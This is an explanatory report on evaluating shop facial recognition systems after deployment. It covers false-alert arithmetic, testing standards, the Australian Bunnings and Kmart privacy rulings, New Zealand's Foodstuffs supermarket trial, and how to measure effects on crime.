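# Evaluating facial recognition after deployment: lessons from retail trials and regulator rulings

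## How a shop's facial recognition system works and where it can go wrong

Live facial recognition is software that compares the face of everyone passing a camera, in real time, with a stored list of faces called a watchlist. Shops use it to spot people whom their staff have recorded as offenders. When a face looks enough like one on the list, the software alerts staff, who decide what to do. Phones that unlock by face recognition use similar software, but a phone only checks one cooperative owner against one stored face. A shop's system searches a whole list on the shop's behalf, and the shopper may well be looking the other way.

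Shops have adopted facial recognition quickly. New Zealand's two Foodstuffs grocery cooperatives, one for each main island, were using it permanently in 28 supermarkets by 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* lists B&M, Home Bargains, Sports Direct, Farmfoods and Spar as British users of the Facewatch platform. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020, and how its staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of bad matches.

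Regulators in four countries have examined such systems. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, ran an inquiry alongside a supermarket trial and found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*). Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against the hardware chain Bunnings in 2024. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews her decisions, later found for Bunnings on the main point but agreed that the chain had breached several privacy principles (Defsec, *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition in New Zealand stores following Australian win*). Britain's Information Commissioner enforces the data protection law that governs watchlists there. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition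 in its stores for five years.

### One shopper, step by step

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 supermarkets, tried facial recognition in 25 of them from February to September 2024 and then kept using it. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the procedure in unusual detail. The report is the company's own account of what staff should do, which can differ from what they do in practice.

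What happens to a shopper in one of these supermarkets can depend on an incident some weeks earlier, which may have had nothing to do with her. After someone threatens a checkout worker, damages property or steals a high-value item, staff look through the security camera footage for a picture of the culprit's face. They may enrol a person on the watchlist if they "reasonably believe, based on supporting evidence" that the person did one of these things, returned in breach of a trespass notice issued for it, or actively helped the offender. Two authorised staff members must first confirm that the person meets the criteria and that the picture is a good one. Staff may not enrol anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. An offender's entry lasts up to two years and an accomplice's three months. Each store keeps its own list and does not share it with other stores.

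No court or police officer takes part in any of this, so the first possible error is a wrongful entry, where someone is put on the watchlist for something they did not do. That person suffers the consequences, and usually learns of the entry only when a member of staff comes over. This happened to Byron Long, a customer of the British chain B&M. Staff told him that the footage of him was due to be deleted three days after they confronted him, and he says he could not have proved his innocence without it, according to Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*. Better software would not help someone like Long, because it would send staff after him more reliably.

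The woman reaches the door, where signs in English and te reo Māori announce the system and a camera captures her face. The software finds the face in the image, aligns it and uses a neural network to convert it to a set of numbers called a template. The network has been trained to produce similar templates from different photographs of the same person and different templates for different people. The software then compares her template with the template of every person on that store's watchlist.

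The system works well only within certain limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution and anything covering the face. Patrick Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these limits a "capture envelope" in *Face Recognition* (2026). Bad pictures make the software overlook people, but they can also make it match the wrong person. Grother gives the example of an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that earned a high similarity score against somebody else's face. A blurred watchlist picture can therefore trigger alerts on strangers. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical reading of the New Zealand inquiry, Sagen reports that the Privacy Commissioner's office named four factors behind a serious misidentification. One was Foodstuffs' failure to check for low-quality images before the trial went live.

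Each comparison produces a match score, the software's measure of how similar the two faces are. If the score reaches the threshold, the software raises an alert. Foodstuffs set its threshold at 90% when the trial began, raised it to 92.5% during the trial and now uses 93%.

Those percentages invite a misreading. Foodstuffs North Island calls its setting an "accuracy level", and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner described the earlier one as a "likelihood of the images matching". Neither the score nor the threshold is a probability of being right. Scores do not even share a scale from one product to the next. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2025 product gave them 0.41, which on its scale was a strong match; a 2014 product gave them 0.56, which on its scale was a failure; a third returned 6,803.72, another strong match.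 The New Zealand trial points the same way. Every alert in it had scored at least 90%, yet staff confirmed only 1,208 of 1,742, about 69%. (Some of the rest may have been correct alerts that staff never resolved, so the true share could be higher.)

The shop chooses the threshold. A higher setting gives fewer false alerts, which are alerts about someone other than the person in the watchlist entry, but more missed matches, in which a listed person passes the camera and no alert follows. A false alert affects a stranger like the woman buying milk. A missed match leaves staff and other customers without the warning that the shop installed the system to give, and nobody in the building knows it happened.

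If a shopper matches no one on the list, the software deletes her image and template within 60 seconds. If it finds a possible match, it alerts authorised staff, and two of them must compare the pictures. They act only if both find the faces "reasonably identical". An alert that they judge correct becomes a confirmed match, but this is still a human judgement and does not prove who she is.

The two-person check can fail because staff don't carry it out properly, or because both checkers get it wrong. The New Zealand inquiry found cases in which staff approached shoppers without two people verifying the match. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often better than people at matching faces and that its errors fall on the hard cases, so the people checking its matches may be unable to correct them. In a false alert, the software has picked a stranger out of thousands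 because she resembles the listed person. The second checker sees the same two pictures as the first, and will tend to make the same mistake. A second check helps, but nobody should assume that the two checkers' errors are independent.

A misidentification occurs when staff mistake a shopper for someone on the watchlist. It can happen because staff accept a false alert, or because a guard approaches the wrong customer after a correct one. If staff reject a false alert on the screen, the shopper notices nothing. During the trial, a woman in Rotorua broke down in tears after a misidentification that the store put down to "human error", according to 1News' *Foodstuffs claims success in facial recognition trial* (2024). She later took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the technology was discriminatory, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *New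 Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. Human error may explain the mistake, but staff would have had no reason to look at her twice without an alert, so an evaluation has to consider the software and the people around it together.

The last step is correcting mistakes. Shoppers can ask a Foodstuffs store whether they are on its list, ask it to correct the information it holds about them, or email a request for removal. Foodstuffs North Island asks people to include in that email the store, the date and time of the incident, what happened and the reasons for removal, but someone listed by mistake may not know which incident the entry refers to. Staff can remove people "in limited circumstances", and head office audits how they use this discretion. A quarterly review checks for poor images and for entries that keep producing false alerts. Misidentified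 people can also choose a resolution led by tikanga, Māori customary practice. If none of this works, they can complain to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Shoppers in Britain have found the process harder to follow, and some described by Retail Gazette struggled to find out why staff had approached them or how to challenge it.

### Why a very accurate system can send mostly wrong alerts

Very few people who enter a supermarket are on its watchlist, so even a low false alert rate can make many of the alerts staff receive wrong. Suppose a store has 100,000 visits, 20 of them by listed people. If the software misses listed people 10% of the time and raises a false alert on one in 5,000 visits by anybody else, staff would receive about 18 correct alerts and 20 false ones.

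| Invented example | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by listed people | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Visits by everyone else | 20 | 99,960 | 99,980 |
| All visits | 38 | 99,962 | 100,000 |

Staff receive 38 alerts, and 20 of them (53%) flag the wrong person. Yet the software handled 99,978 of the 100,000 visits correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99.98% accurate.

Facewatch gives the same 99.98% figure for its own system and reports more than 50,000 alerts in a single month. An accuracy figure is usable only if readers know what it is a percentage of. If Facewatch means that 99.98% of its alerts are right, about ten shoppers a month were wrongly flagged. If it means that the software treats 99.98% of all passing faces correctly, the invented store has the same accuracy, and more than half of that store's alerts are wrong.

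The share of alerts that are wrong depends on the threshold and on how often listed people visit, as well as on the quality of the software. If listed people made 200 of the visits instead of 20, with the same error rates, only about 10% of alerts would be wrong. A result from a store with many returning offenders therefore does not apply to a store with few. With 20 visits by listed people, a stricter threshold might cut false alerts to one in 20,000 visits but raise the miss rate to 25%. The store would then get 20 alerts, of which 5 would be wrong, and miss 5 listed people instead of 2.

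The length of the watchlist matters too, because each extra face on it is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard model. If *f* is the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, and the list holds *N* faces, then the chance of a false match somewhere on the list is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when *f* is very small.

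If *f* is one in a million and the watchlist has 200 faces, the false alert rate is one in 5,000 visits, as in the example above. If 25 such stores pooled their lists into one of 5,000 faces and kept the same threshold, the rate would rise to about one in 200, or roughly 500 false alerts per 100,000 visits instead of 20. Foodstuffs presents its store-only watchlists as a privacy safeguard, and on this model they also make the system considerably more accurate.

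NIST notes that the formula does not apply to every search algorithm. Most make *N* separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the false match rate steady however long the list grows. For products that use these exceptions, only a trial with a full list will show the rate. A shop planning to merge its lists should find out which kind of algorithm it has bought.

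### Three kinds of test

The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795, covers technology evaluations (laboratory tests on stored images), scenario evaluations (staged tests with volunteers) and operational evaluations (tests in live use). NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting* stresses that each produces a different type of result.

A laboratory test, as ISO (2007) defines it, runs the algorithm on images already collected. NIST runs the best-known tests and computes false match rates from over a billion pairs of images, enough to measure very rare errors. But the test conditions are easier than those in a shop. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system fails to recognise a person about one time in 500 when comparing police mugshots. The figure is about one in 30 when faces from a kiosk camera are compared with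 visa photographs. Recognition is harder at a supermarket entrance than at a kiosk. There are no large collections of images taken in difficult conditions in which everyone's identity is known.

Foodstuffs North Island cites NIST's finding that its supplier's software is highly accurate on "wild" images, meaning photos of people who were not posing. This is a fair reason to choose that supplier, but the finding doesn't give the error rate for a particular store. NIST's test did not use the store's cameras or watchlist pictures, or include staff who check an alert before approaching a customer.

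Staged tests put live volunteers in front of cameras. The testers know who every volunteer is, so they can count missed matches directly, which is almost impossible with ordinary shoppers. In a seeded test, they put volunteers on a watchlist and have them walk past the shop's own live cameras. But volunteers seldom pull a cap down or hurry in behind a trolley, as real shoppers might, and their watchlist pictures may be better than a frame of security footage. Staged tests also use too few volunteers to measure rare false alerts. If the false alert rate is one in 5,000, a hundred unlisted volunteers walking past once each will most likely produce no false alerts, and testers could learn very little about the rate from that result. Staged tests also can't find wrongful watchlist entries, because the testers write the entries themselves.

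Evaluation in live use, which a separate part of the standard covers (ISO, 2012), tests the system with the real cameras, the real watchlist and staff under real pressure. Only this one of the three types of evaluation can show whether the system reduces violence or distresses customers. Its weakness is that nobody knows for certain who the shoppers are. When the system misses a match, it makes no record, and within 60 seconds it deletes the image that might have revealed the miss. When it raises an alert, it deletes the face that triggered it at midnight, and head office keeps an email with the details but no picture for three years. An auditor who arrives a week later can count the alerts that staff confirmed but cannot use the system's own images to check whether staff were right.

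The Commissioner counted rapid deletion among the safeguards that reduced the intrusion on ordinary shoppers to an acceptable level, so a shop can hardly keep the data longer just to make evaluation easier. Evaluators have to get their evidence from volunteers whose identity is known, ordinary security footage if someone saves it in time, and notes that staff write at the moment of the alert.

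## What regulators require an evaluation to show

A shop that scans every customer's face must be able to justify doing so in law, mostly with facts about how bad the problem is, whether the system helps, and what else the shop could have done. In Australia, the Privacy Commissioner and a tribunal examined the same system in the same hardware stores and reached opposite conclusions on these points.

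Australian law counts a face image as sensitive information when someone collects it for automated identification. A shop normally needs consent to collect such an image, and a sign at the door is not usually enough. Two exceptions matter most to shops, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide from the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). One covers serious threats to someone's life, health or safety, where getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The other covers unlawful activity connected with the business. Under both, the shop must reasonably believe that collecting the images is necessary.

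In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025), a ruling on the retail chain Kmart, Australia's Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind says "necessary" means more than helpful, desirable or convenient, but less than essential. To judge whether a shop's belief is reasonable, she considers the system's suitability, the shop's alternatives, and proportionality, which is whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. The tribunal used the same factors when it reviewed her earlier ruling on Bunnings.

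### Four questions and the evidence that would answer them

Nobody can weigh benefit against intrusion without first knowing how serious the problem is, so in practice a retailer has four questions to answer.

1. Is the problem serious? The best evidence is a set of incident records for each store, showing what happened, how often, whether anyone had a weapon and whether the culprit had offended there before. That last item is easy to leave out, but a watchlist can only help against people who come back. OAIC expects a chain to assess stores separately where their risks differ, and to record why it treated any group of stores as alike.

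2. Does the system work against that problem? OAIC wants to know whether the software identifies people correctly and also whether using it deals with the threats or crimes in question. Seeded tests and checks on past alerts bear on identification. To learn whether crime falls, someone has to compare incidents with and without the system. The shop should also allow for known limits, such as bad lighting, tricks that offenders use to avoid recognition, and correct alerts that arrive when staff can do little about them.

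3. Would something less intrusive do? A shop needs a written assessment that it made before buying the system, ideally with results from trying other measures. It does not win the point by showing that no single alternative performs exactly as well. OAIC asks whether other methods could practically and effectively serve the same end. A narrower use of facial recognition also counts as an alternative, for instance one that covers only part of the store or keeps less data.

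4. Is the remaining intrusion justified? An evaluation can count the people scanned, check how long the system keeps their data and who can see it, and find out how often staff approach the wrong person and what happens to people with wrongful entries. Setting all this against the benefit is a judgement, and reasonable people will differ on it even when they agree on every number.

### How Bunnings lost and then won

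Bunnings began with a two-month pilot of facial recognition in November 2018, according to Vladimirova in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. From January 2019 to November 2021, it used the technology in at least 62 stores in Victoria and New South Wales. The software compared each customer with a database of people whom the chain linked to violence, organised theft or other misconduct in its stores. When the software found a match, an employee compared the two pictures before anyone told the guards, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The software deleted the data of customers who didn't match after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

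The consumer group CHOICE reported on Bunnings' use of facial recognition, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) opened an investigation in July 2022 (Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act*). Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against the company in a determination dated 29 October 2024 and announced on 19 November. She accepted that Bunnings had reason to suspect crime in its stores, but not that it could reasonably believe it needed to scan everyone to respond.

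Australia's Privacy Commissioner doubted the system's effectiveness mainly because it worked only against repeat offenders whom Bunnings had already enrolled, and so did nothing about first offences, according to DMAW Lawyers' *Bunnings, Biometrics and the APPs*. She also thought that Bunnings had less intrusive tools available and that scanning every customer was disproportionate to the risk. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* argues that she focused on exceptions such as balaclavas and face masks and gave too little attention to Bunnings' evidence that the system had stopped repeat offenders.

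Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered it afresh and found on 4 February 2026 that Bunnings could collect the facial images without consent ([2026] ARTA 130).

The tribunal heard extensive evidence about how serious the problem was. A manager in Box Hill described threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days, and one in Broadmeadows estimated about one violent, threatening or aggressive incident a day, according to Information Age's *Bunnings gets go ahead for facial surveillance*. Bunnings also calculated that the top 10% of offenders accounted for at least 66% of its losses from theft. A small share of offenders therefore caused much of the loss, as must be the case for a watchlist to be useful, but they were not necessarily repeat offenders. Someone who stole one expensive load could also be in the top 10%.

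On effectiveness the evidence was thinner. Bunnings told the tribunal that the system had generated alerts in the "high hundreds", that staff found it highly effective, and that it had picked out particular returning offenders, whose cases the company described. Sparke Helmore's *Bunnings use of facial recognition appeal panel decision decided collection is authorised* adds that the experts for the two sides wrote a joint report. They agreed that it was reasonable for Bunnings to explore new security controls aimed at repeat offenders. (Agreeing that a company may explore something is weaker than agreeing that it works, and would support a pilot more readily than three years in 62 stores.)

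Bunnings' security manager, Alexander MacDonald, conceded that people who were not in the database committed the "vast majority" of incidents, and that the system could not recognise listed people who had covered their faces. He still maintained that Bunnings needed the system because repeat offenders were responsible for a significant share of theft and other crime.

If there were 900 alerts, and all 62 Bunnings stores ran the system from January 2019 to November 2021, each store had an alert about once every ten weeks. The New Zealand supermarkets averaged more than two a week per store. The same low count could result if Bunnings had listed few people, which would make the system marginal; if those people had stopped coming, which would make it a success; or if they came in masks and the software missed them, which would make it a failure.

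None of this evidence compares incidents in stores with and without the system. The tribunal still found that facial recognition, together with Bunnings' other security controls, was "effective and suitable to identify known offenders" (quoted in Dowdle, *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia*). The evidence supports that finding quite well. The tribunal also accepted that identifying offenders made theft and violence less likely. That further inference is plausible, but the evidence for it was mostly the experience of staff.

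### Why the Commissioner and the tribunal disagreed

The two bodies used the same framework and knew about the same weaknesses, but they disagreed about the system's purpose and what Bunnings had to establish.

| | Commissioner, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | All retail crime, including first offences | Repeat offending by known offenders |
| Effectiveness | No use against people not on the list | Effective at identifying people on the list |
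| Alternatives | Several less intrusive tools available | No other measure could identify repeat offenders as reliably |
| Intrusion | Out of proportion to the risk | Serious, but limited by fast deletion and justified by the danger |
| What Bunnings had to establish | Emphasis on whether the system was objectively necessary | Reasonable grounds for believing it was necessary |

How effective facial recognition appeared depended largely on how the problem was defined. Suppose a store has 100 incidents a year, people on its watchlist cause 20 of them, and facial recognition prevents half of those 20. It has then reduced repeat offending by listed people by 50% and all incidents by 10%. A retailer will prefer the first figure and a critic the second, but an evaluation should report both, because a customer worried about violence does not care whether the person threatening her has done it before.

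The tribunal had a fair reason for the narrower definition, since Bunnings had set the system up to deal with repeat offenders and had other measures for everyone else. But the definition also affected how the alternatives compared. Guards and ordinary cameras will always look worse than purpose-built software at recognising known faces among thousands of customers. Extra guards might compete well if the task is to make the store safer, because they can also respond to first-time offenders.

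Bunnings' particular circumstances also counted in its favour. Its stores are very large, have several entrances, let some customers drive in, and sell axes, screwdrivers and drills. King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* warns other retailers to be careful about applying the result to themselves. A shop in different circumstances, such as a bookshop, could use the same software and deletion settings and still fail the test.

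### The breaches that remained

The tribunal ruled for Bunnings only in part. It upheld Kind's findings that the chain had given customers inadequate notice, had left facial recognition out of its privacy policies and had not put proper practices and procedures in place. One entry notice said that video surveillance "may include facial recognition", and a privacy poster in the stores did not mention the technology.

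Bunnings argued that naming the technology in its privacy policy would tip off offenders. The tribunal answered that advance notice can deter them. If prominent signs keep some offenders away, a store with cameras, software and signs may see less crime even if the software rarely recognises anyone. Comparing that store with one that has none of the three therefore cannot show how much of the reduction is due to the software.

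For an evaluator, the most important governance failure was the missing risk assessment. According to OAIC, the tribunal said that Bunnings should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" assessment from the outset. Bunnings had taken legal advice, briefed senior managers and trained six staff members, but the tribunal regarded its measures as piecemeal. A documented assessment would have recorded, before anyone saw results, what the system was meant to achieve, which alternatives the company had considered and what could go wrong. Without it, an evaluator has to reconstruct the system's purpose from witnesses who already know the results.

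The case ended there, and Kind said in a statement that she had not appealed (OAIC). Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision* (2026) dates the statement to 5 March. Kind described the ruling as a useful case study for retailers "rather than a green light".

### Should the tribunal have asked for a controlled trial?

Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, fears that a shop will now need only "a risk-management narrative based on personal statements" to scan people without their consent. This is too strong a description of the case, because the evidence also included alert figures, worked examples and an expert report, and much depended on the stores themselves. Her concern has some merit on effectiveness, though, because staff who like a security system tend to remember the days when it worked and cannot see the incidents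 that would have happened without it.

The law requires a reasonable belief, which is less than scientific proof. King & Wood Mallesons explain that the tribunal had to decide whether Bunnings' view was reasonably open to the company. It did not have to decide whether facial recognition was objectively necessary or which side had the more persuasive view. The rule also makes practical sense, because a retailer must form its belief before switching the system on, when it cannot yet have results from its own stores.

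This seems legally right. But the tribunal found that Bunnings was entitled to think facial recognition would help, so a vendor who presents the ruling as proof that the technology reduces crime is misusing it.

The reply also gets weaker with time, because a belief that was reasonable at the start deserves less credit later if the company could have checked it and didn't. In January 2019 Bunnings had two months of experience from one store and could hardly have known much. By late 2021 it had nearly three years of experience from 62 stores, and could have compared those stores with its others or with their own earlier records.

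### Kmart and the cost of not looking

In the Kmart ruling of 26 August 2025, both the problem and the evidence were weaker. Kmart used facial recognition against refund fraud, in which someone claims money back for goods they never bought. It started in one store in June 2020, added 27 more between July and December 2021, and stopped on 15 July 2022, four days after the OAIC opened an investigation.

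The system captured five or six images of every person who came in, and again of everyone who went to the returns counter. It compared the face at the counter with those of people who had entered the store, and with a list of suspected refund fraudsters shared between stores. If someone asked for a refund in suspicious circumstances, such as without a receipt, staff could quickly call up footage of that person arriving. The published ruling redacts what staff were looking for, but presumably they wanted to see whether the customer had walked in carrying the item.

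Kind accepted that refund fraud was a real problem and agreed with Kmart that a person can reasonably believe a system is necessary without hard evidence that it works. But she criticised the company for doing so little to find out whether the system worked. Kmart had intended to review it after 12 months of continuous use. It blamed the pandemic, masks, and inconsistent use and reporting by stores for disrupting the plan, and said that only the last three or four months gave a fair picture. Kind looked at the 2022 figures separately and still thought they reflected the system's limits.

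Kmart had described five techniques for committing refund fraud without proper proof of purchase. She judged the system better suited to three of them, but noted that Kmart had warned staff in its own guides of limits even for those three. Overall, she found the system "partially suitable".

The published ruling omits the number and value of the frauds that the system prevented, but Kind calls both small, including relative to the estimated scale of refund fraud. A count of prevented frauds can be too low because it leaves out fraudsters deterred by the cameras, or too high because it includes refusals based on suspicion, which may have been unfair to honest customers. Kind also compared the savings with Kmart's annual revenue of A$9.2 billion, which came from more than 200 stores, although the system ran in only 28 and in most of them for less than a year. Almost any pilot would look trivial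 by that comparison. She also calculated an average per store, which is a fairer measure, but the published version omits the figure.

Kind's reasoning on alternatives is harder to fault. Kmart could have moved the returns counter to the entrance, so that nobody could pick an item off the shelf and "return" it. It could also have put radio tags on goods, hired more loss-prevention staff, or required proof of purchase and identification. Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was equally effective. Kind rejected this because shops normally combine several security measures, and it is hard to tell how much any one contributes.

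Kmart also could not show that it had considered other options. Its internal standards required a comparison with reasonable alternatives, but according to its compliance checklists, the previous loss-prevention team "did not hand over any assessments". The checklists listed an assessment planned for early to mid-2022, but Kind found no evidence that it took place.

Alternatives to facial recognition can also cause harm, and an evaluation should count it. Kmart began requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns in August 2024. Between then and March 2025, threatening incidents related to refunds rose by 85%, compared with 28% for other threatening incidents, according to its owner Wesfarmers in iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. Wesfarmers, which also owns Bunnings, attributed this to the loss of facial recognition. But Kmart had stopped using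 the technology two years earlier, and its witness told Kind that the new returns rule had caused a significant rise in aggression. The figures are therefore better evidence that requiring proof of purchase increases aggression than that facial recognition had prevented it. They are still a reason not to assume that the less intrusive measure is harmless.

Finally, Kind weighed the benefit against the scanning of everyone who entered, "potentially tens or even hundreds of thousands" of people, nearly all under no suspicion. She conceded that the performance figures became available only afterwards, but said the system's narrow purpose and practical limits were already apparent when Kmart adopted it.

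Kmart differs from Bunnings on almost every point that mattered to the tribunal. Bunnings was mainly trying to stop violence and theft by known offenders, while Kmart was trying to save money on refunds, although some fraudsters threatened staff. Bunnings deleted unmatched data in milliseconds, but Kmart had to keep each customer's facial data at least until they might come to the returns counter. Kmart could also redesign its returns process, whereas Bunnings could not easily redesign a warehouse. The Kmart decision may not stand, however, because Kind wrote it before the tribunal criticised her approach in Bunnings, and the tribunal is now reviewing it, with hearings due in early 2027 (OAIC).

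### New Zealand's answer: make the intrusion smaller

The retailer Foodstuffs North Island designed the safeguards for its trial with feedback from the office of Webster, the New Zealand Commissioner. Kind had no such trial to assess in either case. Webster set out to learn whether facial recognition made a significant difference to serious retail crime compared with less intrusive options, and whether it complied with the Privacy Act.

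In a finding announced in June 2025, Webster judged the trial effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, based partly on Foodstuffs' estimate of the effect. He also found that the intrusion was high, because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The safeguards included enrolment limits, fast deletion, separate watchlists, two-person checks, access restricted to trained staff, and a ban on using the images as training data.

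Deletion mattered so much partly because of the number of scans. The system scanned faces 225,972,004 times, often the same person repeatedly, or roughly 187,000 scans for each match that staff confirmed. If every scan counted as a substantial intrusion, it is hard to see how any plausible benefit could outweigh them all. Webster's office reasoned that deleting unmatched images left "very little privacy impact" on most visitors. Kind took a stricter view in the Kmart ruling, finding that every collection affects the person's privacy, however short the retention. The Bunnings tribunal took a position between the two. It found that holding a facial image for four milliseconds is still collection, and serious, but that quick deletion makes it easier to justify.

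By Webster's reasoning, the system is lawful partly because of its safeguards, so an evaluator has to test them like any other claim about performance. Testing matters because staff in the trial sometimes skipped the two-person check. Webster told Foodstuffs to bring its documented processes and system settings into line with actual practice before making the system permanent or extending it.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) also asks readers to treat the results with "a degree of caution" because developers abroad had not trained the software on New Zealand's population, which leaves a doubt about bias against Māori and Pacific people. That doubt would remain even if the estimated fall in violence were exactly right, because it concerns whom the errors affect.

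A shop may have to show that facial recognition is necessary before using it, but can get good evidence of this only by using it. New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code has since addressed this problem by letting an organisation run a limited trial before the necessity requirement applies, according to Squire Patton Boggs. This seems better than leaving a tribunal to work out years later what a retailer believed, provided that the trial is designed to show whether the technology is necessary and that the shop stops using it if it isn't.

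### What Australia now expects of retailers

OAIC updated its guide on 29 July 2026 to reflect the Bunnings decision. The guide keeps the reasonable belief standard but gives much more detail about the evidence needed to support that belief. Scanning everyone to investigate unlawful activity is appropriate only for very serious cases, "such as repeated acts of theft, violence and abuse". Before they start, retailers should carry out a privacy impact assessment, a structured study of how a project affects people's privacy and how to reduce the harm. OAIC strongly recommends publishing it.

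The guide also addresses the gap that the Bunnings case exposed. The OAIC says that effectiveness "is not a one-time assessment", and tells retailers to decide how to measure it and to keep reviewing it while the system runs. It suggests periodic audits of whether the system is still effective and necessary. A shop that buys the system from a vendor keeps these responsibilities, so it cannot rely on the vendor's accuracy figures alone.

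The requirement to consider each store separately may be the hardest for a large chain to meet. A store with daily threats and one with occasional shoplifting could run identical software with identical error rates, yet only the first might be able to justify it. Chain-wide averages would hide this difference. Information Age reports that Bunnings hopes to bring facial recognition back within about 18 months of its tribunal victory. It can start from that ruling, but under the new guide it should also decide in advance how to judge whether the system is working in each store.

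## Measuring whether the system reduces crime and violence

A retailer can count a store's incidents before and after it switches on facial recognition, but the system may explain only part of the difference, or none of it, because recorded crime in supermarkets varies a lot anyway. Foodstuffs North Island announced in September 2024 that serious incidents across its 320 or so stores had fallen by 42% in April to June from the quarter before, and incidents of all kinds by 8%. In July to September, incidents of all kinds rose by nearly 5%, to 41% above the level a year earlier. Only 25 of the stores had facial recognition. An effect of 10% or 20% is hard to detect among much larger swings with other causes.

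The evaluator needs to know how many incidents the same stores would have had in the same months without the system. This can't be observed, so evaluators estimate it from comparison stores that don't have the system. Because the two groups may have had different crime levels from the start, evaluators usually compare how much each group changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. CRA's *New challenges to Difference in Differences analysis in competition cases* (2021) describes its use in competition cases, for example to estimate how a new store opening nearby affects prices.

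### A worked example

Suppose a chain installs facial recognition in 25 stores and leaves 25 similar ones as they are.

| Invented example: serious incidents | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 stores with the system | 600 | 480 | −20% |
| 25 comparison stores | 500 | 450 | −10% |

Incidents fell from 600 to 480 where the system was used and by 10% where it was not. If the group with the system had followed the same trend as the other group, it would have had 540 incidents, so the estimated effect is 60 fewer incidents, or 11% of 540. A before-and-after comparison attributes the full drop of 120 to the system.

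An evaluator could also subtract one group's change in incidents from the other's, which gives 120 − 50 = 70 incidents. The answers differ because the groups started at different levels, and the evaluator should choose a method before seeing the data.

Both calculations assume that the two groups would have changed alike without facial recognition. Nobody can prove this, but an evaluator can check whether they changed alike in earlier years. The assumption fails if, say, the police begin patrolling near several of the trial stores in the month the cameras start operating.

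A before-and-after comparison will overstate the system's effect if managers install it in stores that have just had a bad spell. A store that averages 10 serious incidents every six months will sometimes have 15. If managers pick it for that reason, it will probably have about 10 in the next six months anyway, and the system will seem to have cut incidents by a third. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using several years of earlier data or by choosing comparison stores that had an equally bad spell.

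A better solution is to choose the stores at random. The chain could pair similar stores and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the system. Managers then can't favour the worst stores, and any remaining differences between the groups are due to chance, which statistical analysis can account for. Stores could still report incidents poorly during the trial.

A trial with 50 stores and about 2,000 incidents could produce an estimated 11% fall in incidents by chance, even if the system had no effect. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the estimate (on a logarithmic scale) is the square root of 1/600 + 1/480 + 1/500 + 1/450, or about 0.09. The 95% range runs from a 25% fall in incidents to a 6% rise. Real incidents also cluster, since one person may cause several, which makes the range wider. Collecting more months of data would narrow it.

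### How Foodstuffs North Island ran its trial

The New Zealand supermarket trial has come closer to this method than any other shop trial so far. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Trial* (2024), a privacy assessment written before the trial began, describes a plan for up to 25 stores to use the system for six months while at least 25 comparable stores kept their existing security. The company hired Scarlatti, an independent analytics firm, to design and evaluate the trial. It ran for seven months instead, from 8 February to 7 September 2024, in 25 New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets. Stores logged incidents in Auror, a crime-reporting platform, according to the company's notes on the trial, published by Scoop.

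Foodstuffs did not assign stores at random. Sagen writes that some trial stores had used facial recognition before the company halted it in 2021. O'Shea (2024) reports in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that Consumer NZ, a consumer group, found the technology in 29 of the company's stores in November 2022. If any trial store was still using it during the "before" period, the trial would understate the effect.

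According to Foodstuffs North Island, repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded incidents in the stores with facial recognition from 2023 to 2025, against 47.1% across all stores. This gap may partly reflect a sensible choice to use watchlists in stores with more repeat offending, but the system may also have created some of it. The company says that trial stores became about 40% better than comparison stores at recognising people under trespass notices. Better recognition lets staff record someone as a repeat offender who would otherwise be recorded as a stranger.

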